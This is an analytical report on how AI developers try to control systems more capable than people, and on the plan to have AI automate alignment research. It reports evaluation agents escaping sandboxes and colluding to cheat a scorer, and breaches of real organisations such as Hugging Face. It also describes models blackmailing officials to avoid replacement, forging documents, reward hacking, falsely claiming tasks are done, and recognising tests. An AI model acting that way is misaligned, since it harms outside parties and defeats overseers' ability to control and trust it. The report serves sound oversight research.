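# AI companies' plans for controlling systems more capable than people, and the strategy of delegating alignment research to AI

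## What control means, and what a credible plan would need

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind think they may soon build systems more capable than the people who make them. Their researchers say that aligning such systems is an unsolved problem, and their most developed plan is to have AI do much of the research needed to solve it. To judge that plan, readers need some vocabulary and a basic understanding of how developers train current systems.

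### The terms

Alignment concerns a system's aims, not how much it knows or whether those aims are good. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, gives an example of each distinction. An aligned system might try to do what its user wants but be too stupid to manage it, and a system that runs a huge phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that over 100 experts helped to produce, leaves open whose intentions count, since "alignment" can refer to the intentions of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. The developers' intentions are the ones that matter here because the plans under discussion are theirs.

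*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. The paper's example is a system that gives a confident answer that humans fail to fault, although it has the information to know the answer is wrong. By contrast, if an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it had no record of overdue maintenance, it has made a mistake, and ordinary engineering practice deals with mistakes fairly well.

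Control is developers' ability to direct, correct and stop a system, whether by shaping its aims or by limiting what it can do. Many researchers use "AI control" only for limiting what a system can do, so the term can mean different things in different papers. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to Bengio and colleagues, some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

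Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people it must match. Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind plan for a system that equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They see no fundamental obstacle that would hold AI at the human level, but they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. The border between the two levels is also blurry, because a system with only human skills might achieve things that no group of people could if its owners ran it at great speed and in very many copies.

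### How developers train a model, and what the training depends on

Developers build a model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and picks up most of its knowledge, but it does not yet reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour, and for years their main tool has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and developers use these ratings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give. They then repeatedly adjust the main model so that its answers get higher predicted scores.

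If developers push this too far, the model produces nonsense that still scores well. They therefore charge the model for drifting away from its earlier self, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains. The quantity they maximise is roughly

reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance is a statistical measure called KL divergence and β sets the price of drifting.

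Human ratings are expensive, so developers have looked for ways to rely on fewer of them. In Constitutional AI, people write down principles and a model judges answers against them. Those principles can partly replace continuous human judgement, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), notes that Constitutional AI still began with a round of human feedback. Labels produced by AI can also be brittle or open to exploitation, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

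Mathematics and code don't require a person to rate each answer, because a computer can compare an answer with a known result or run the code against tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) orders the sources of reward by how directly they depend on human judgement. In the most direct case, a person supplies an answer or a criterion for each task. In the next, developers turn such judgements into evaluators that they can reuse on many outputs. In the least direct, the reward comes from the model itself, from a stored reference or from what happens in an environment. Human preferences still play a part in training, though. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training text for Claude Opus 5, a model from the summer of 2026.

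Training that rewards an AI system according to a person's judgement works about as well as that judgement does. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI call RLHF very effective when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. But suppose a reviewer has to approve a program that an AI system wrote, and the program is too long and complex for anyone to read. (Burns and colleagues use nearly the same example, with a million lines of extremely complicated code.) She can run the program and see whether the output looks right, but she cannot tell whether it does what the user wanted in the cases she did not try, whether the AI answers her questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run at all.

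If her approval is also the reward in training, her errors shape the next version of the model. She may reject good work because she cannot follow it, and training then discourages work that exceeds her understanding. She may also approve bad work that looks good. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Approving bad work is probably the more dangerous error, because nothing draws attention to it. A second AI could review the program for her, but then someone has to judge the second AI. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable system.

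In 2023, a program that people couldn't read was a thought experiment about future models. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe something close to this at the leading companies, where AI writes 75% or more of new code by the companies' own account. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of AI output is overwhelming reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for an expert to understand, and they call approval without comprehension "meaningless". Their evidence about the companies is thin, consisting mostly of company figures and remarks by individual employees. In open-source AI projects, they measured more code and fewer review comments per line, which is at best an indirect sign that people understand less.

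How much does a weak supervisor cost? Burns and colleagues tried to measure it, and since they had no superhuman model, they used a small model as a stand-in for the human. A model at the level of GPT-2, which is far weaker than GPT-4, labelled the training examples. GPT-4 learned from those labels, mistakes included, and a separate copy learned from correct labels to show what was possible. The researchers then calculated the share of the gap that the student had closed:

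(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the bad labels did no harm. On standard language tasks the value was typically about 0.5, and it rose to nearly 0.8 when the researchers changed the training to favour confident predictions. Results were particularly poor on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment work. So a strong model can outdo a weak teacher, but the researchers still concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also had correct answers to score against, which nobody would have for work that no human can evaluate.

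An AI system can learn the wrong lesson even when all the feedback it gets is correct. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old location.

### Two ways to keep a system safe

A developer can try to give a system the right aims, and can also limit the damage if that fails. Shah and colleagues plan to do both. To shape the system's aims, they want better supervision and a wider range of training situations, including ones that people or other models design to make it fail. To limit the damage, they treat the model as an untrusted insider, an idea borrowed from computer security. The company restricts which files and networks the model can reach and logs what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases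 to a more capable monitor that uses more.

The reviewer with the unreadable program could do the same on a small scale by running it on an isolated machine and having another model watch what it does. She would not need to judge what the AI was aiming at. Isolation makes the program less useful, because it cannot do jobs that involve the outside world. Such limits also get harder to maintain as systems become more capable, because a system can find ways around them that its overseers did not think of and take steps that they do not recognise as harmful.

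If developers use a monitor's alarms as a training signal, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour and keep doing it. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor out of training, which means giving up a source of feedback.

### Five tests of a credible plan

Developers of most technologies release a product in stages, watch for harm and fix what they find. Shah and colleagues argue that this approach is inadequate when a single incident could significantly harm humanity. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Developers likewise need some confidence in advance that a plan for controlling very capable AI will work. The five tests below were devised for this report and have no official standing.

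1. What exactly will the developers do?
2. Can they test each step before lives depend on it?
3. What result would stop them?
4. Who decides, and what binds them?
5. What happens if the plan fails?

"We will use AI to supervise AI" is a goal, though it is easily mistaken for a plan. Shah and colleagues come closer to a plan when they propose that two copies of a model each learn to point out flaws in the other's output to a human judge, because someone could build that and see whether it works. They still call their document a roadmap rather than a solution, because many of its steps are open research problems. A plan can reasonably depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet, provided the company names those discoveries and explains what it will do if nobody makes them.

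Testing in advance means testing on weaker systems, so the evidence is useful only to the extent that those systems resemble the next one. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not jump far when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If they are right, developers can find a plan's flaws as they go. But the assumption doesn't limit how quickly one step follows another. If AI speeds up AI research, people could have very little time to react to test results, even if each step is small. Models also now often recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret.

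A plan has to state in writing, in advance, which results would stop the work, because once the results are in there will usually be some reason to carry on. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how far AI has automated their research, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger a limit. Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they cannot, development of that piece would halt until they can.

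Some researchers doubt that anyone can draw such lines well. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that worries people. That seems right, since a team might fully understand how it is building something dangerous and still pass the audit. But a line that nobody can locate will not stop anyone, so a concrete but imperfect one seems better.

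Who decides matters because the people with the authority to stop often have the most to lose by stopping. A company that writes its own rule can usually rewrite it, and most published policies in this area are voluntary. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors be independent of the team they review, and that a unit lose its authority to release anything after repeated failures. Even a company bound by firm rules has rivals, and Shah and colleagues warn that restraint by some developers may accomplish little if an incautious one races ahead. That warning supports rules that bind several companies at once, but a company can also use it as an excuse for having no rules.

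To guard against failure, engineers commonly layer several safeguards so that one still holds when another breaks. This works only if the layers fail independently. If the monitor is a copy of the model it monitors, a single flaw in their training could compromise both, and the monitor might not report the problems it detects. Developers also need a way to reverse mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues would require companies to roll back affected releases after a pattern of failed audits, but they point out that flaws in AI-written research can spread into the models that developers train with it. Developers would have to notice such a flaw and then retrain the model to remove it. If the reviewer finds a fault in her program after her colleagues have used it to train the next model, withdrawing the program will not repair that model.

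## How well developers control the systems they have today

AI developers have reduced some kinds of misconduct in their models, but in 2026 those models still broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, had already argued that developers' control is weak. Its short dossier *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* collects examples from 2024 to early 2026.

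### The case from examples

According to MIRI, engineers cannot find and repair the faulty part when a model misbehaves, because its behaviour comes from training. Instead, they change the instructions or the training and see whether the problem goes away. MIRI's example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. Musk described unsuccessful attempts to fix this by changing the instructions and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model.

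Users can also get past a model's training, which is called jailbreaking. According to MIRI, the right few words can make any model to date behave in ways its developer did not intend, and people often find them within hours of a model's release.

In a 2025 experiment that MIRI cites, Lynch and colleagues gave models a goal in an artificial workplace and threatened to replace them. In at least some cases, models from every developer in the experiment blackmailed officials, leaked secrets or did something similar when nothing else would achieve the goal or prevent the replacement. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude Opus 4 forging legal documents and leaving hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo also found that more capable models schemed more often, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursued a hidden objective. MIRI concludes that models deceive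 more as they become more capable, and that they increasingly recognise the tests that would reveal the deception.

Hardly anyone disputes the examples. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists many of the same ones in *Alignment is not solved*, a post that is far more hopeful than MIRI's dossier. The dossier opens with a 2023 statement, co-written by Leike, that OpenAI had no solution for controlling superintelligence. MIRI and Leike disagree about whether the bad behaviour is going away, and a list of examples cannot settle that. MIRI rarely says how often the behaviour occurs, and some of its worst cases come from staged scenarios or unfinished models. It also omits that Anthropic, according to Leike, mitigated most of the early Opus 4's deception before release.

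### The incidents of 2026

The incidents that came to light in July 2026 were not staged. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). That report summarises an inquiry by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

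The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The test was also extremely hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

METR and Redwood read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Early accounts had described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, but according to OpenAI, most of them already had the right answer by cheating and reasoned that the scorer might reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

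After OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six runs, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to a total of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then had its own incident while running one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American reported that one sequence by Mythos 5 was the clearest case AISI had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without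 specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It asked readers to treat the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

### Failures of aims, configuration and monitoring

When a model does something harmful, the fault may lie in what it was trying to do or in the information and access people had given it. One way to tell which is to ask whether its actions would have been acceptable if its beliefs had been true.

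Many of the OpenAI agents ignored the limits on what they were authorised to do. One noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but served the goal. Another held back until a fellow agent told it to go ahead, then treated that message as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical", so the model was able to recognise the limit. OpenAI traced part of the problem to a training run that contributed to the model. The training reinforced complex cheating, which became more frequent over the course of the run.

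Anthropic's models were mostly acting on false information. The company had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but after a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment, they did have access. Their assigned exercise was to break into a target. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

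That is fair for the early part of each run, but it seems too generous for what some of the models did later. In all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognised that the system it was attacking was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar on the systems showed the year 2026. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible sign that more advanced models respond better, but says it would need more testing to be confident. That caution is right, because the evidence comes from only three models in three different scenarios.

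AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and they used it to do things outside the test's intended scope. They did not escape from anything, so stronger containment would not have helped unless it removed that access.

Monitoring failed at both companies. An OpenAI team saw signs of the unsanctioned communication and internet access in late May, more than a month before the attack. In early July the company opened a security incident, fixed what it had found and resumed the evaluations. But the leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company found it only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations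 it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that might have prevented the break-in. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but OpenAI had not applied them to these evaluations. The company estimates that its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because it concerns the system OpenAI was running in August, and for its review of the incident OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. METR and Redwood did not check the claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

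All three organisations ran the models without the full protections customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did, and neither model in the AISI incident is on sale in the form AISI tested. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the chatbot an ordinary customer uses, and stronger evidence about AI that works inside a company, on research systems, with tools and long stretches of time to itself. An AI system doing alignment research would work under much the same conditions.

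OpenAI has since required chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluation that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

### Tests with no honest way to succeed

The agents at OpenAI misbehaved most seriously on tasks they could not solve. Developers test for that tendency by giving a model a coding task that it cannot complete honestly and watching what it does. For example, two of the automated tests might contradict each other, so that no correct program passes both. A trustworthy programmer would report the problem, while a dishonest one might write code that detects which test is running and returns whatever answer passes it.

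Anthropic runs a test of this kind and publishes the results in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, the same rate as its predecessor Opus 4.6, according to a summary by the technology site All Things How. With an added instruction not to cheat, the rate fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 but only to 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier member of the Mythos line, cheated in 37.5% of attempts without the instruction and 20% with it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on its system card.

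Most ordinary coding tasks have an honest solution, so the 45% does not mean that Opus 4.7 cheats on nearly half of them. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a small test, perhaps of 40 attempts. If so, only three attempts separate 45% from 37.5%. Even so, the effect of the instruction is large enough to take seriously. Opus 4.7 follows a rule against cheating much better than Opus 4.6 did, but it is no more honest than Opus 4.6 without the rule.

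OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a similar test by Apollo Research, which gave the model an impossible programming task and checked whether it claimed to have finished. GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Because the Claude figure measures attempts to cheat rather than false claims of success, comparing the two does not show which company's model is more honest. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests for covert action, which Apollo defines as strategically hiding or misrepresenting something that users or developers would consider important. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the comparison models.

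OpenAI has tried to estimate how often its models misbehave in real work. It took records of coding sessions inside the company, cut them off partway and had GPT-5.5 continue them with simulated outside tools. A monitoring model then graded the final turn from 0 to 4 for the severity of any misconduct. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misconduct was minor. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits the user had set on code changes, or acted when the user had only asked a question. About one case in 10,000 reached severity 3 for both models, and none reached 4.

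Such a low rate is reliable only if the monitor grades misconduct accurately. On 21 transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, the monitor gave that grade or higher 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then tested how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of misconduct by deleting the description of each category from its instructions. The monitor still graded 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or above, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases graded 3 or 4, so they could easily have missed a serious problem of a new kind. This is another reason to doubt that monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face agents so early, since the monitor's instructions didn't yet describe that behaviour.

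### Automated auditing and the improvement in 2025

Leike's case for optimism rests mainly on automated auditing, which uses three AI models. The auditor receives a scenario to explore, such as an assistant that helps people shop on the dark web, and tries to get the target, the model developers want to assess, to misbehave. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target's conduct. People don't have to conduct or read each conversation, so a developer can repeat the audit after every change to the training. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best overall measure of alignment that Anthropic has.

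The scores improved a lot in the six months after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sonnet 4.5, released in September, scored much better, and Opus 4.5, released in November, scored better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike adds that other tests and users' impressions are consistent with the audits.

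Anthropic made particular progress on agentic misalignment, the name Lynch and colleagues gave to the blackmail and leaking in their experiment. To counter it, the company created training examples, reinforcement learning tasks and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike writes that from Sonnet 4.5 onwards this behaviour "went to essentially 0". This considerably weakens MIRI's dossier, because its most alarming experiment tested models that Anthropic has since improved upon. It also suggests that developers can train away a specific fault once they know about it. But Anthropic aimed the new training at this very behaviour, so the models may have learned how to act in that type of scenario without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere.

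Leike wrote sometime between GPT-5.2's release in December 2025 and mid-April 2026. His evidence therefore ends with the models of late 2025, and he did not know about the incidents that came to light in July.

Results for later Claude models mostly support his view. In Anthropic's audit, Opus 4.7 did modestly better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of misconduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. These are the company's judgements of its own products, and they don't establish whether agentic misalignment in particular has stayed near zero. OpenAI's record is less favourable. Besides the rise in false claims of completion with GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

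The improvement that Leike measured at Anthropic seems real, and it continued into 2026 at a slower pace. He also concluded from it that developers had solid evidence they could manage such misalignment while scaling up reinforcement learning. That conclusion looks weaker now, because OpenAI's internal model was learning to cheat in more complex ways during this kind of training. Leike does not claim that the problem is solved, and says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce.

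### Why audit scores can improve while serious incidents occur

Opus 4.7 did better than its immediate predecessors in Anthropic's audit, but it also kept attacking a system after recognising that the system was real. Both results can be correct, because an audit measures how a model tends to behave in chosen scenarios, and a single bad run is enough to cause an incident.

Serious misconduct may simply be too rare to show up. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500. If an audit sampled 1,000 runs of the same kind at random, the chance that it would contain none of the bad ones is

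(1 − 1/23,500)^1,000 ≈ 96%

A real audit does better than random sampling because the auditor looks for problems, but it can find only those its scenarios bring out. Use also grows, and a developer that halves the rate of misconduct but runs the model ten times as often should expect five times as many incidents.

Longer tasks add to the risk in a similar way. Suppose a model has a chance p of doing something seriously wrong at each step, and that the steps are independent. Over n steps, the chance of at least one serious error is

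1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a ten-step task goes wrong about 1% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 63% of the time. The real risk could be higher because the steps are not independent. OpenAI found that the agents behind the Hugging Face incident had used extraordinary amounts of reasoning, and that some turned to riskier strategies the longer they worked. A short audit conversation would end before this shift occurred.

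The same bad habit also does more damage in a more capable model. MIRI describes a 2024 test in which a fault made it impossible to complete a hacking exercise as OpenAI had intended. OpenAI's o1 model got the answer by working around the fault, without leaving OpenAI's test systems. In 2026, agents with a similar habit broke into another company. Developers can't easily train the habit away, because the persistence behind it is also useful. GPT-5.5 completed 93% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 73% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI credits the gain to the model's persistence.

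An audit with a single target also cannot show how agents influence one another. At OpenAI, agents adopted goals from their peers, and at least one dropped its objections when another told it to proceed.

Models that recognise a test may behave better during it, which would inflate audit scores. Apollo found signs in 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples that the model suspected an alignment test, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. Leike thinks the effect on Anthropic's scores is minor, and he has some evidence for this. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 prone to suspect it was being tested, the model became less suspicious and also behaved better. If its good behaviour had depended on suspicion, it should have behaved worse. He does not extend this conclusion to other companies' models.

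In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for part of a test. Suspecting a test gives a model a reason to behave well if the test seems to be about ethics, but a reason to attack if it seems to be a hacking exercise. Training a model to be less inclined to suspect it is being tested might make audits more accurate and prevent some of these attacks. It would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which carried on after working out that its target was real.

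## The proposal to have AI do the alignment research

Leike wants people to build an AI that does alignment research about as well as they do, and have it take over the problem of aligning a superintelligence. He does not expect people to solve that problem by themselves. He first proposed this approach in March 2022, when he worked at OpenAI, in an essay on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He wrote that a complete solution might be beyond human ability, so researchers should aim for a "minimal viable product", start-up jargon for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Here, that would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

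An AI system can work faster than a person and try many ideas at once. Leike also thought that judging an alignment idea was easier than coming up with one, so researchers could generate a million proposals and look for the best. At the time, the field had more promising projects than people to carry them out, and automation would let companies turn computing power into research. The main drawback he saw was that most of the daily work in alignment research resembles other AI research, so a system that helps with alignment might speed up AI progress even more.

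OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023 with *Introducing Superalignment*, by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. MIRI cites the statement as an admission that OpenAI had no solution for controlling superintelligence. OpenAI gave a new team four years to find one by building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and running it on a vast scale. To align this first researcher, the team would develop training methods for tasks that people find hard to judge, then search the model's behaviour and internal workings for problems. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that its methods caught them. To succeed, the team would need evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

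The team did not last, and Leike moved to Anthropic, where he restated the plan in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. By then the goal was a model as good as his team at alignment research, and one that they "trust more than ourselves" to do it well. This was more demanding than the 2022 goal of a useful assistant. The general approach had also spread. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, a post from April 2025, called it "alignment bootstrapping" and listed Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several individual researchers among those whose plans rely on it.

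### One generation at a time

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at AISI criticise the plan but give the clearest available model of how it might run. They treat AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of the current agent, Agent N, work with human researchers on aligning its successor, Agent N+1.

Suppose a company uses Agent 3 and wants to know whether Agent 4 is safe. Copies of Agent 3 design tests that might catch Agent 4 lying, compare ways of training it and look inside it for signs of hidden aims. The company then combines all the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates

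P(Agent 4 is not scheming | evidence)

or the probability, given the evidence, that Agent 4 is not scheming. The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that if the company put the risk at 1% for each of a hundred such agents, about one of them would turn out to be scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys Agent 4, which then helps to assess Agent 5.

To qualify for that job, Agent 4 must have honest aims, and the company must be able to judge Agent 4's research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent 5. If no one can assess the research, the process fails at Agent 5 even if Agent 4 means well.

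The AI's share of the work grows over time. At first, people choose the research directions and weigh the evidence, while agents run experiments and try to improve scores on measures that people designed. Later, the agents invent the measures and draft the safety assessments, and people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

Leike expects AI to take over one type of task after another, rather than one employee's job after another. He gave figures in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. According to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. The reason for such high figures is that people's time limits everything they still have to do. If AI does a share *a* of the work and the number of people stays the same, total output can grow by a factor of at most

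1 ÷ (1 − a)

Automating 90% of the work therefore allows ten times the output, and 99.9% allows a thousand times.

The process starts with Agent 0, which must not be scheming. People have to establish that without a trusted AI researcher to help them. From then on, each generation depends on the one before. If every agent has a 98% chance of being aligned given that its predecessor was, ten steps succeed about 82% of the time and fifty steps about 36%. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Later agents may do better safety research, which would improve the odds, or they may face harder problems.

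Bowkis and colleagues, like Leike, hope that small gaps between generations will keep each problem easy enough for the current agent to solve. But halving the gap doubles the number of steps, so it makes the process safer overall only if it cuts the risk of each step by more than half.

The programme could fail because a scheming Agent 0 sabotages the research. The researchers might also find no way to align the next agent, but they would then at least know they had failed and could stop. Undetected errors in the research would be worse than this, because the company would deploy a misaligned agent believing it was safe. Bowkis and colleagues do not say what probability would be "good enough" or who should decide, so a company could follow their outline and still have no rule for stopping.

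### The argument behind the plan

Leike has never laid out his case as a formal argument, but it seems to rest on four premises.

1. People could, in principle, work out how to align a superintelligence.
2. A human-level AI can do any research that people can do.
3. Developers can align such an AI with methods like today's, because people can read and understand its work.
4. The solution will arrive before anyone builds a system that needs it.

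If all four premises are true, developers only have to align the human-level researcher. Leike asserts the first premise only conditionally. He wrote in 2026 that if people can figure out how to align superintelligence, a human-level AI can too, and in 2022 he conceded that people might not be able to.

He has a fallback in case they can't. He told Filan that before working on superintelligence, a human-level AI researcher would work out how to align a better version of itself, which could bring more brainpower to the problem. People would then only need to align a system one step beyond the present ones. This plan requires less of people but relies more on the successive AI systems, because every later step depends on research that people could not have done themselves.

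### Whether people could solve the problem at all

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) rejects the first premise. He argues that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody could guarantee it even if it had one, and that aligned systems could still seriously harm society.

On the target of alignment, Großmann argues that human values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time, and that AI systems may themselves change them. This is true, but the plan does not depend on a settled account of human values. It depends on an AI researcher doing what its developers intend, and the safety assessment addresses the even narrower question of whether the next agent is scheming. Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, but he warns that intentions are hard to pin down too, because people can call any bad outcome unintended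 after the fact. He recommends fixing the target in advance. Yet one of his examples suggests that some intentions are already clear enough. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then carried on.

The claim that alignment is unsolvable rests largely on results from computer science. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. For systems that can carry out any computation, whether they meet an alignment requirement on every possible input is undecidable, which means that no procedure can give the right answer for all of them. A finite number of tests also cannot certify how a system will behave in an unlimited range of situations.

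These results concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges. They rule out a procedure that works for every possible system, but developers choose which system to build and could choose one that is easier to check. Similarly, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop running, but people routinely prove that particular programs will. So people might build one superintelligence that they have good reason to trust, even though they could not certify an arbitrary one.

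The limits matter more for Leike's end goal. He told Filan that aligning superintelligence would require far more confidence than a set of tests can provide, and that he would be excited to have some formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees. Großmann points out that such guarantees hold only if the formal specification is right and the accompanying model of the world is accurate enough. Those conditions are hard to meet when the system will act in an open and changing world.

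The paper makes a good case against expecting a general guarantee, but it does not show that people can't solve the problem in the sense the plan requires. There is also little evidence that they can. In 2023 OpenAI pointed to promising preliminary experiments and increasingly useful measures of progress. The progress since then, including the improved audit scores of 2025, has come from systems that people can still largely understand. People can reasonably work on the problem without knowing whether it has a solution, but building a superintelligence on the assumption that someone will find one is much less reasonable.

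Großmann's remaining argument, that aligned systems are not enough, exposes a gap in the plan, though it has no bearing on whether people could align one. An automated research programme would use many agents at once, and agents that behave well individually can still behave badly as a group. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Groups of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models did, but their solutions scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that such studies don't show that the individual models were perfectly aligned. Still, the Hugging Face attack is reason enough for a safety assessment to test many copies of Agent N+1 together.

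### Whether a human-level AI could do what people do

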